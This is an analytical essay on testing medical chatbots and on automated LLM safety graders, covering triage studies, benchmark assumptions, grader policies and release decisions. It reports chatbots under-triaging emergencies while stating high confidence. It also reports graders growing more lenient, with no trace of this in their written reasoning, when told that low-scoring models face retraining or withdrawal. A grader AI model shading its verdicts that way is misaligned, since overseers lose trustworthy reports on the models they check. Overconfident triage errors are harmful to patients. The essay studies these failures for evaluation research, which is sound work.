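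Much of the information about the symptoms never reached the models. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message described only part of the problem. In seven of those, the person mentioned more symptoms later. As a result, the models named a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, compared with about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario.

More information was lost between the models' replies and people's final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 39% were correct, so people did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

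The models were also inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean told Riddle that in one pair of users, only the one who had written "the worst headache I've ever had" was sent to hospital. A doctor would have asked how bad the headache was.

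These communication problems explain most of the errors in naming a condition, but not most of the errors in choosing what to do. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the wrong next step 44% of the time. Involving people raised that error rate by only about 12 percentage points.

Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. The researchers also had another language model play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right next step 57% of the time, more often than real people did, and their scores poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

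The participants were not ill or frightened, so this was still an indirect test of what patients do. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models are also old. OpenAI told Riddle that it had since corrected some of the problems. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit. Two prominent 2026 studies, of ChatGPT Health and of a Microsoft diagnostic system, tested newer models but did not include members of the public, so they can't show whether real users benefit.

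### ChatGPT Health and the urgency of care

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the chatbot judged urgency, with testing starting within days of the launch. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without test results and vital signs. The researchers then varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care, which produced 960 prompts. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency and could not ask questions first.

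Three physicians used published guidelines to decide which answers were acceptable. Half the cases were "clear", with one right triage level, and half were "edge cases", with two acceptable neighbouring levels. The researchers called the lowest safe level the "acceptable clinical floor" and counted advice as under-triage only if it fell below that floor.

| Right answer | Responses | Acceptable | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
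|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |
| Edge cases (two acceptable levels) | 480 | 96% | 0.6% | 3% |

These figures give an overall accuracy of 81%, with less than 5% of responses below the floor. Anyone who saw only those two numbers would not know that the chatbot under-triaged half of the clear emergencies.

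Those totals are also easy to achieve. A program that told everyone to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, without reading their symptoms, would have given an acceptable answer to 63% of the prompts. It would have under-triaged only 7%, but those would have included every clear emergency. Scoring by net benefit would reveal this flaw because it gives a missed emergency more weight than an unnecessary appointment.

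The edge cases raise the total because most allow either a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours or the emergency department. In one, a 45-year-old has had two spells of numbness in one arm in a week, which suggests a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke". The study's supplement, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*, accepts the doctor's visit because a rapid-access clinic can be as good as a hospital for some patients. It also acknowledges that a chatbot can't tell whether the patient can get to such a clinic, so the same answer could be safe for some patients but not others. The guideline it cites calls for specialist assessment within 24 hours, and a patient told to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours could easily miss that deadline.

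The 52% figure for emergencies has the opposite problem, because it comes from only two illnesses. The chatbot under-triaged the case in 28 of 32 responses about a worsening asthma attack and 5 of 32 about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. When the researchers later added four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), all 128 responses recommended the emergency department. Across all six illnesses, the chatbot under-triaged the case in 17% of responses. The rate for real patients would depend on which emergencies they had.

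The ketoacidosis responses show that a good exam answer can be bad triage advice. In some, the chatbot identified "early or mild" ketoacidosis, which an examiner asking for the diagnosis would have marked correct, but still told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Most people who ask a chatbot about a new symptom don't have test results. In the cases without them, ChatGPT Health advised 95% of those who could safely have stayed at home that they should see a doctor. This is less dangerous than missing an emergency, but it would cause many unnecessary appointments if people followed the advice. When the prompt mentioned that a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, the chatbot changed its answer in 13% of edge-case responses, compared with 3% otherwise. About half of all these changes were towards less urgent care.

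Its stated confidence was only slightly lower when it was wrong (76% on average) than when it was right (79%). *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) similarly reports that the chatbots rated their confidence as high in almost every answer, including all 23 in which they under-triaged an emergency. A patient therefore couldn't use these ratings to decide when to get a second opinion.

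Ramaswamy and colleagues also checked when ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a suicide helpline. It appeared in only 4 of 14 cases in which a patient mentioned suicidal thoughts. It appeared slightly more often when patients hadn't described a method than when they had (20% of responses against 17%). The researchers emphasise this difference, but it depended on a few cases. The stronger finding is that the banner appeared unpredictably.

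### Criticisms of the test

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT Health performs in real conversations. According to DHInsights, OpenAI also argued that the tool is meant for conversations in which users add context by answering follow-up questions. The researchers replied that their cases were complete and clearly written, so the chatbot was unlikely to do better with real patients' incomplete descriptions.

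Neither argument is conclusive. A chatbot that can ask questions might make up for an incomplete description, so it doesn't necessarily perform best on clearly written cases. But participants in the Oxford trial could talk to the models for as long as they liked, and many still left out important symptoms. Ramaswamy and colleagues had no data on real use, which OpenAI is in a much better position to provide.

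In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the test's format affected the results. They gave the same 60 cases to six newer models, though not to ChatGPT Health itself. They also rewrote the cases as a patient might, without changing the facts, and let the models answer either with a letter or in their own words. The next table covers the four emergency cases.

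| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, in the original test format | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Patient's style | Free text | 50% |
| Patient's style | Letter only | 21% |

The 50% figure should be read with care, because no answer in that group recommended waiting for weeks. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get medical care that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The automated graders scored only the main recommendation, which they often placed in the "24 to 48 hours" category.

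Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that a rate that changes this much with the format reflects the test rather than the models' ability. They are right that such advice is much better than telling someone to wait two days. But it only keeps the patient safe if she owns a meter, takes the reading, understands it and leaves for the hospital. Neither a letter grade nor a physician's rating of the answer as safe can show whether she would.

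They also question the asthma cases. A physician who checked a sample of their results disagreed that the patient needed the emergency department. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate in the original study falls from 52% to 16%. One physician's opinion isn't enough to overturn a label that three others based on guidelines, especially for the version in which blood tests show that the patient is struggling to breathe out carbon dioxide. But the 52% depends so heavily on the asthma cases that it is a poor estimate for emergencies in general.

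The researchers propose a test in which a chatbot can ask questions and get scripted answers before it gives advice. The chatbot could then gather information without another language model playing the patient. The test would still leave out real patients, who may not know the answers.

### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Microsoft published much better results in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, asking questions, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it diagnosed 83% of very hard cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. According to Park Jeong-min (2026) of the Korean news site iNews24, the hard set contained 304 cases from the *New England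 Journal of Medicine*, and physicians without references got 22% of them right.

These results are strong evidence that AI can diagnose difficult cases when it can request the information it needs. They support using such a system to suggest possible diagnoses to a doctor, who can then order a confirming test. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home (2026), much of the improvement came from the underlying models, with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performing best. The models in the Oxford trial are therefore a poor guide to how well current AI can diagnose.

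Microsoft's benchmark results may still be a reasonable guide to what happens when patients use a chatbot, which Microsoft didn't test. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the cases were simulated and that the study did not establish any effect on patients' health. In a written case, the system can get a finding by asking for it, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly.

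The headline scores also measure diagnosis rather than urgency. A system could recognise ketoacidosis in every patient who had it and still send some of them home, so the 80% on emergency cases isn't the share of patients it would send to the right place. And very hard published cases are unlikely to include many people who only need to rest, the group for whom ChatGPT Health's advice was least accurate.

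The scores also don't measure how well a doctor would do with the system's help. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors with a language model diagnosed cases only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone. The physicians in Microsoft's comparison were also generalists, whereas specialists or teams would normally handle cases this hard. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which could answer some of these questions.

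### BenchmarkCards

A benchmark is a standard set of test cases with a method of scoring them. In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) argue that a benchmark score predicts performance in use only if certain assumptions hold, and that designers usually leave these unstated. They propose that designers list them on a "BenchmarkCard". The card records who wrote the cases, whether the cases contain all the necessary information, whether the conversation has more than one turn, who makes the final decision and what outcome the benchmark measures. Anyone planning to use a model can then mark which assumptions hold for their intended use.

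Similar questions show how the tests of medical advice differ.

| Test | Who described the symptoms | Could the AI ask questions? | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford trial, models alone | Doctors, in full | No | The model's answer |
| Oxford trial, with people | Members of the public acting as patients | Yes | The person's final answer |
| ChatGPT Health | Clinicians | No | The level the chatbot chose |
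| MAI-DxO | Simulated cases | Yes | The system's diagnosis |

Raman and colleagues divide the assumptions into two types. *Task assumptions* are about the conversation, for example that patients describe their symptoms as fully as doctors do. Researchers can check these by comparing test conversations with real ones, and improve the benchmark if they don't match. *Outcome assumptions* are about what happens afterwards, for example that patients follow the advice. Even a perfectly realistic set of conversations can't confirm these.

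Raman and colleagues use the Oxford trial to illustrate the difference between task assumptions and outcome assumptions. The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had doctors' full descriptions, 83% with single messages written by patients, and 64% with conversations of several turns. People using the models named one in 34% of cases. Raman and colleagues attribute the 31-point drop from 95% to 64% to task assumptions, and the further 30-point drop to outcome assumptions. On this account, a more realistic benchmark could have revealed about half of the total drop in advance.

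The split is approximate because each assumption's contribution depends on the order in which researchers remove them, and the last 30 points are whatever remained. The calculation is also about naming a condition. For choosing the next step, which matters more to a patient, the whole gap was about 12 points, and the models' own errors were the bigger problem.

The proposal therefore calls for testing in stages. A developer first compares the card with the planned use, then collects a sample of real conversations to test the task assumptions, and improves the model where its performance drops. Next, the developer identifies which outcome assumptions matter most and lack evidence, since only those need a behavioural study or a randomised trial. Raman and colleagues cite a 2026 trial in which health workers preferred notes they had written with a language model's help but did not get better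 at choosing which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. A developer who had measured only the workers' opinions would have expected the tool to help.

One objection is that this would cost too much. Raman and colleagues answer that a few samples are enough to test task assumptions. That may be true for assumptions about how patients write, but a few samples are not enough to test for rare and dangerous errors. A chatbot that handled 30 emergency conversations without a mistake could still be missing as many as one emergency in ten.

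Better models would not remove the need for this kind of evaluation. The models in the Oxford trial already named a relevant condition in 95% of complete cases, so a higher score on that test could hardly have closed the 60-point gap. A newer model might close some of it by asking better questions, but a developer would need to test it with people to find out. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that BenchmarkCards are untested, and there is no evidence yet that they help anyone make better decisions about using a model.

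### What a disclaimer rules out

The card begins with the intended use, which is hard to identify for a general chatbot. OpenAI said at the launch that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew. But Ramaswamy and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the product as designed to recommend "how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician", which is triage. The disclaimer therefore doesn't exclude triage, the use that the researchers tested.

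One of the study's peer reviewers was unsure whether OpenAI had true emergencies in mind, and asked the researchers to present their work as a stress test. The researchers agreed, but pointed out that HealthBench, OpenAI's own set of health tests, includes emergency referrals. This is good evidence that the company expected such questions. But treating it as proof of an intended use would be unwise, because companies might then stop testing for the most dangerous things people do with their products.

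Regulators in both the US and the EU can also look beyond a company's disclaimers and consider its advertising. The EU's high-risk list includes emergency patient triage, but it is less clear whether that covers a chatbot advising someone at home.

Whatever the legal answer, a developer can predict that people will ask these questions. Girish Nadkarni, senior author on the ChatGPT Health study, told Healthcare Brew that people will realistically use such tools for diagnosis whether or not they are meant to. A developer could start by testing common uses and those in which a mistake would do the most harm, without having to test every possible question.

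Doctors already distinguish between these uses. Adam Rodman, who researches AI at Harvard Medical School, told Riddle that a good time to use a chatbot is just before or after seeing a doctor, but discouraged people from using one to triage an emergency. A doctor can correct the chatbot's mistakes at an upcoming appointment, but may not get the chance if the patient is using the chatbot to decide whether to make one. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, argued that a chatbot's advice is "substantially better than nothing". That may be true, but most people in the Oxford trial's control group had a search engine or their own knowledge, and they did at least as well as those with a chatbot.

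A developer that relies on a disclaimer could test whether it works by showing it to half the participants in a trial like the one in Oxford, then counting how many in each group would stay at home because the chatbot told them to. The ChatGPT Health researchers cite evidence that people follow AI medical advice even when it is poor. If the disclaimer made no difference, the developer would have to assume that people were using the chatbot to decide whether to see a doctor, and test it for that use.

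## Automated safety graders told about the user and the decision

Fraile Navarro and colleagues let chatbots answer health questions in free text, then used other language models to sort the answers by urgency. A language model that scores another model's outputs is an *automated grader*, also called an LLM judge. Safety testers rely on graders because people can't read tens of thousands of answers. For an evaluation to reflect a particular use, the grader has to apply the standard for that use, which may depend on who is asking and what they will do with the answer.

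### The pass mark inside a grader

A typical grading prompt contains a safety policy, the conversation to be graded and an instruction to reply in a fixed form, such as "YES-UNSAFE" or "NO-SAFE". A short program reads and counts the verdicts. The policy sets how bad an answer must be to count as unsafe.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much this pass mark matters. They took five safety benchmarks, each with its own questions and grader. Thirteen open models answered each question once, and all five graders marked every answer. These are the results for the questions from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

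| Grader | What it counts as unsafe | Share of answers marked unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | Specific and convincing help | About 45% |
| HarmEval | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
| HEx-PHI | At least 4 out of 5 for breaking the policy | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

The graders run on different language models, which explains some of the spread, but the three that share a model (StrongREJECT, HarmEval and HEx-PHI) still range from 29% to 45%. A company that wants its chatbot to avoid a subject might choose the strictest standard, and one worried about usable instructions for a crime might choose JailbreakBench's. The choice of grader also affects which model looks safer. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places, but one model adapted for finance ranged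 over nine places in the ranking of 13.

### The same advice for different people

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested whether giving a grader information about the person asking changes its score. They used Reddit posts to write questions about health and personal finance that anyone might ask, and put these questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and a chronic illness.

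The grader, OpenAI's o3, estimated how likely the advice was to cause harm, how severe the harm would be and how good the safeguards were, then scored it from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It graded each answer once for a generic user and once with a client's profile. The scores below are approximate.

| Client's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
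|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, finance questions | 5 | About the same |
| Medium, health questions | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

A score of 5 means "safe" and 3 means "somewhat unsafe". The same answer could get either score, depending on the user. Advice to put all spare money into paying off a credit card might suit someone with savings, but leave someone without any unable to pay for medicine.

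The models had been given only the bare question, so they couldn't have adapted their advice to the client. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to each question. They took the facts from two lists, one of what professionals said mattered most for safe advice and one of what regular chatbot users said they would be likely to mention. The lists were nearly the same, and which one they used made no significant difference. For highly vulnerable clients, the score rose from 3 to almost 4, but it stayed about a point below the score given by the grader that didn't have the client's profile.

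These results are a good reason to include the user in an evaluation, but the two-point drop is not a reliable measure of danger. Nobody checked o3's scores against expert judgements on a large scale. Kempermann and colleagues treat the consistent pattern across three models and two subjects as preliminary evidence that the grader was reliable. This evidence is weak because the same grader scored all six combinations, so any bias it had could have affected them all. It might, for example, give lower scores to any advice for a client described as poor and ill. The researchers could test this by adding hardships irrelevant to the question to the client's description. If the scores fell just as far, they would reflect the description of the client rather than the risk from the advice.

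### Whether graders follow a stated standard

An evaluator may also need to change the standard itself. A newspaper's writing tool must be able to describe violence that a general chatbot might avoid. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested whether 13 graders could adapt to such changes. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three were specially trained to grade safety.

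Write f(x, s) for a grader's verdict on a message x under a safety policy s, and let c be a note with background information. The researchers defined two measures over a set of messages:

- *Context-sensitivity* is the share of messages for which f(x with c, s) differs from f(x, s).
- *Steerability* is the share for which f(x, s′) differs from f(x, s), where s′ is a changed policy.

Both measures count changed verdicts whether or not the new verdict is right, so the researchers also compared the verdicts with human labels. They used 779 prompts in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, 194 English prompts that mention slang or events after July 2024, and 1,000 examples from Sorry-Bench, a public benchmark.

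On the English prompts, a note explaining the unfamiliar term raised the graders' average F1 score, which balances missed unsafe messages against false alarms, by 0.06, or about 10%. Irrelevant notes did little harm. On the multilingual prompts, notes gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the graders could already interpret the regional terms.

The graders were much worse at following a changed policy than the standard one. One changed policy treated anything about self-harm as safe and anything about sex as unsafe. Another treated any mention of a sensitive subject as unsafe, even a request for help. On the multilingual prompts, the graders changed about 5% of their verdicts on average, when they should have changed more than 15% under the new policies. Their balanced accuracy was 67% under the standard policy but 57.5% and 54% under the changed ones, and guessing would score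 50%.

When the researchers left the standard policy out of the prompt, the graders applied it about equally well. A benchmark that uses a conventional policy therefore can't show whether a grader is following the policy in the prompt or relying on what it learned in training. Alloula and colleagues warn that an organisation may write its own policy but get verdicts based on an AI company's policy.

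Most of the graders could follow instructions well. When the policy said that only mentions of ball sports were unsafe, they applied it almost perfectly to messages about sports and other harmless subjects. But some graders, including the Claude models, often marked harmful messages unsafe even when they had nothing to do with sport. This rigidity can be useful because it makes it harder for a developer to get a pass by writing a lenient policy, but it is a problem for a sexual health service whose policy is legitimately different.

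Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, got a much stronger response than Alloula and colleagues did. They asked five models to grade records of what AI agents had done, first under a strict policy and then under a lenient one that covered the same risks. Each grader changed between 32% and 71% of its verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe, the correct direction for a more lenient policy. The response was probably stronger because the lenient policy changed only how much risk was acceptable, while Alloula and colleagues changed which subjects counted as harmful, which went against what the graders had learned in training.

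Graders that change their verdicts in the right direction can still change too many or too few. Given the same pair of policies, DeepSeek-V3.2 changed more than twice as many verdicts as Claude Haiku 4.5. The graders also changed verdicts after edits that should have made no difference. Moving the policy's exceptions to the beginning, without altering them, changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the graders' normal variation. Adding version numbers and notes about a review committee changed 2.5% to 10.5%, mostly from safe to unsafe. GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier model tested, showed no extra changes when the policy was just reworded, so better models may fix part of this problem.

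### Graders that know what follows from the score

An evaluator who describes the use in detail to a grader may also reveal what is at stake for the model under test. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this affects the verdict. The researchers collected 1,520 answers of four kinds: good answers, subtly harmful answers, refusals and openly harmful answers. Three graders (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1) marked every answer as safe or unsafe under four conditions, for a total of 18,240 judgements.

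In the baseline condition, the grader's instructions included nothing about consequences. In the others, the researchers added a short paragraph to tell the grader that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users. They expected the threats of retraining and withdrawal to make the graders more lenient, and the prospect of wide deployment to make them stricter.

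The largest shift on the two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, was towards leniency in the deployment condition. DeepSeek-R1 marked 33.1% of the subtly harmful HarmBench answers as unsafe in the baseline condition and 23.3% when its prompt included a paragraph about deployment, a fall of 9.8 percentage points, or about 14 answers out of 150. On similar answers from WildGuard, the same paragraph made it 2.4 points stricter.

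The average effect was much smaller. The next table averages the detailed results in the paper's appendix over the three graders and four kinds of answer. A negative number means fewer unsafe verdicts.

| What the grader learned | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to retraining | −3.2 points | −1.1 points |
| Low scores lead to permanent withdrawal | −2.0 points | −0.7 points |
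| High scores lead to wide deployment | −2.8 points | +0.4 points |

Gupta and colleagues report average falls of 2.2 to 3.5 points across both benchmarks, but their appendix doesn't support figures that large. They also count 58 of 72 combinations as lenient, including some with no change. In the appendix, the share of unsafe verdicts fell in 46 combinations, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. The graders still tended towards leniency, mostly on HarmBench. Some of this leniency made the verdicts more accurate, because the graders also marked fewer good answers as unsafe.

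The experiment can't establish that mentioning consequences caused the shift. The baseline prompt was a single sentence, and the other prompts added a paragraph headed "IMPORTANT CONTEXT". A fair comparison would have included a paragraph of the same length that mentioned no consequences, because Weng and colleagues found that irrelevant notes alone can change verdicts. But their notes mostly made graders stricter, so extra text doesn't obviously explain a shift towards leniency.

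The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgements. They conclude that reading a grader's reasoning won't reveal this bias. The lack of any matches is surprising, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear now and then in thousands of discussions of harmful answers. Someone should check the search before relying on its result.

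These experiments suggest that a grader may pass advice that would hurt a vulnerable person if it isn't told about the user, and may pass answers it would otherwise have failed if it is told what depends on its score. In principle, an evaluator can describe the patient who will read the advice without mentioning what a bad score would mean for the chatbot. Similarly, an examiner marking a surgeon's exam needs to know the standard for surgeons, but not that this candidate will lose a job by failing. Separating the two is harder when the use is the deployment itself. "Millions of people will read answers like this" is relevant to how much harm an answer could do, but it also suggests that a release depends on the result.

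### Measuring first and applying the pass mark later

One remedy is to have the grader record what an answer contains instead of giving a verdict. A fixed rule outside the model would then turn that record into a pass or a fail for each use. Jeffrey's vaccine laboratory could likewise report a probability and leave the decision to each user.

Alloula and colleagues used this method to produce the correct answers for their test. Human annotators recorded each message's subject and whether its severity was low or high, so the researchers could work out the right verdict under any policy without asking the annotators again. Here are three messages under the standard policy and the two changed ones.

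| Message | Record | Standard policy | Any mention is unsafe | Self-harm safe, sex unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request for self-harm support services | Self-harm, low | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| A factual question about contraception | Sexual content, low | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| A request for an erotic story | Sexual content, high | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

If a grader filled in only the "record" column, its training on what counts as unsafe would be less likely to interfere, and it wouldn't need to be told what depended on the result. An evaluator could also apply a new pass mark to old records when a company gave a system a new role.

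The best evidence for this remedy comes from a variation on the steerability test. Alloula and colleagues removed all mention of safety and had the graders sort messages into "category 1" or "category 2", keeping the same definitions. Steerability more than doubled. Under the changed policies, accuracy rose in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 57.5% to 68.1%. But in another it fell from 68.4% to 49.4%, so neutral labels don't reliably improve accuracy. The experiment supports keeping the word "unsafe" out of the grader's task, but it doesn't test completely separating measurement from the pass mark, because the graders still applied the policy themselves.

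Some systems already separate the grader's scores from the rule that turns them into a decision. In *CourtGuard* (2026), a grader scores a conversation from 1 to 3 for how seriously it breaks the rules and from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A fixed rule adds the scores and labels a total of up to 3 safe, 4 borderline, and 5 or 6 unsafe. A hospital could lower the cut-off without changing the grader. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) applies three sets of costs to the same graders' results. Its analysis favours an extra layer of checks under some costs but not in general.

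However, the pass mark has to match the scale of the scores. In a test described in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), researchers recalibrated graders' confidence scores using data from other subjects but still accepted verdicts only when confidence was at least 0.5. Recalibration pushed many scores below 0.5, so the researchers accepted 37% of verdicts instead of 74%, and the average loss from the resulting decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728. An evaluator who changes or recalibrates a grader therefore has to reset the pass mark.

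Even when measurement is separated from the decision, the grader needs to know about the user. The o3 grader in *Safe for Whom?* had to estimate how severe the harm would be, which depends on who acts on the advice. So a grader would need the user's profile in its prompt, but not the cut-off or the consequences for the model. None of these experiments tried that combination. Researchers could test it by grading the same answers with and without the profile and with and without the consequences in the prompt, asking for a verdict in some cases and a description in others. If the consequences shifted the verdicts but not the descriptions, that would be good evidence for measuring harm before making the decision.

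### Choosing transcripts or settling a release

A grader's verdict is itself an output that feeds a decision. A laboratory can use it to choose which transcripts people read or to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

Graders often agree with people, but a high agreement rate can be misleading. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched human safety verdicts on 269 of 300 conversations, or 90%. The human checkers revisited the cases where they disagreed with it, which may have raised the figure. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a grader of mental health conversations agreed with experts 78% to 87% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A low kappa alongside high agreement usually means that one verdict is so common that two graders would often agree by chance. In *aipsy-judge*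 (2026), the best grader of replies to users showing signs of psychosis reached a kappa of 0.75.

Suppose a laboratory has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are unsafe, and a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. The grader flags 90 of the unsafe transcripts and 990 safe ones. This is very useful for choosing what to read, because staff can find nine-tenths of the problems by reading 1,080 transcripts instead of 10,000. They should also read some of the 8,920 transcripts that the grader passed, since ten of those are unsafe. However, a random sample of 300 would miss all ten about 71% of the time.

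The same grader is nearly useless for deciding whether to release a model. It flags 10.8% of transcripts as unsafe when only 1% are, and if the developer halved the true rate, the flagged share would fall only to 10.4%. Correcting for false alarms would require knowing their rate very precisely. If the developer assumed a false-alarm rate of 10% when the real one was 9%, the corrected estimate would be below zero. As failures become rarer, a release decision depends more on people reading the flagged transcripts.

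*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) similarly recommends using graders mainly for screening and for checking whether an update has made a system worse, not as the final certifier of high-stakes decisions. It also recommends rechecking a grader against human labels whenever its provider updates the model. A laboratory that screens with a grader can choose the cut-off by how much its staff can read. *ConformalGuard* (2026) describes a way to do this for language models that classify things such as suspicious emails. It uses past cases to set a limit on false alarms before deployment, but the limit is guaranteed only if new cases resemble the old ones.

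There is little evidence about what laboratories do in practice. Khan and Hadfield-Menell write that AI companies routinely cite benchmark results in system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models, and that independent auditors use these results when advising on deployment. Weng and colleagues also say that deployment decisions depend on graders' verdicts. Neither paper traces a particular release from the verdict to the decision, so it is unclear how often a person reads the transcripts before the decision is made.

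### Reports that name the decision

If laboratories stated what decision each evaluation served, outsiders could judge whether the grader was good enough for that decision. Weng and colleagues propose a reporting format that could help, a "Judge Card" that would accompany a benchmark and show how often its grader's verdicts change when the policy's meaning changes and how often they change when only the wording does. They recommend making a card for the specific policy in use, because the grader least affected by rewording under one policy was the most affected under another.

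*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents an online tool whose cards cover whole evaluations. The tool gathers published results and shows what is missing from them. Technical readers can see a test's settings, including those of any automated grader. Regulators and other non-specialists get a simpler view with three fixed entries for each benchmark: what it measures, its main caveat and what it is "intended for". The cards don't assign grades or pass marks.

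The tool found large gaps in current reporting. Across 635 benchmarks, the median one had only 10.7% of the documentation that the researchers looked for. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Among pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had results from only one party. Readers will therefore usually lack the information to decide whether a score suits a particular use.

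An "intended for" entry also describes the benchmark rather than the decision someone made with its score. A company might use a benchmark intended for comparing models to approve a model for use with patients. Context specification, a method that Holmes and colleagues illustrate with a rail operator's hiring software, starts from the decision. Before anyone picks a metric, the organisation writes a "Context Brief" that lists who the system affects, the decisions people have to make (such as whether to go ahead with a pilot), and the evidence each decision needs.

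According to the rail operator's brief, recruiters can accept, override or escalate a ranking, and they tend to trust the top candidates when short of time. The brief includes questions about how often recruiters override the software, whether anyone records the overrides, and whether recruiters see the chatbot's summary before the application. A benchmark score for the ranking software would not provide these answers, which would help show whether the recruiters are an independent check.

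There is no good evidence yet that either format changes what people do. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, whose feedback was generally positive. One said the tool would save a great deal of time, but the researchers have not yet systematically studied how people use it. Holmes and colleagues' rail operator is hypothetical, and they say the method still needs to be tried in real organisations with limited time, staff and money. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) describe a related project, still building its infrastructure, that plans to watch large panels of people use commercial AI systems and turn the results into regular indicators for decision-makers.

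Reuel and colleagues point out that developers have not widely adopted earlier documentation forms, partly because filling them in duplicates work. Their tool avoids most of that work by extracting information from existing sources. But it can extract only published information, so a laboratory would still have to write down which decision it used a score for and what pass mark it applied.

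## Frontier models: which safety tests can wait for a named use

The developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, has to decide whether to release it before most of its uses exist, so it can't list every decision the test scores will inform. The same model may summarise leases, find bugs in a bank's software and help an army plan operations. If every test waited for a named use, nobody would test the model before release, and some of the possible harms are irreversible. But running all the tests without a named use would mean giving one verdict for every use, which is the mistake Jeffrey warned the vaccine laboratory against.

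### Whether safety belongs to the model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the second mistake is the more common one. In their March 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that, with a few exceptions, asking whether a model is safe makes no sense without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful link. The email may say only that a deadline is close and the reader should click. The harm is in the linked web page, which is not shown to the model, so the only sure way to prevent a model from writing phishing emails is to have it refuse to write any emails.

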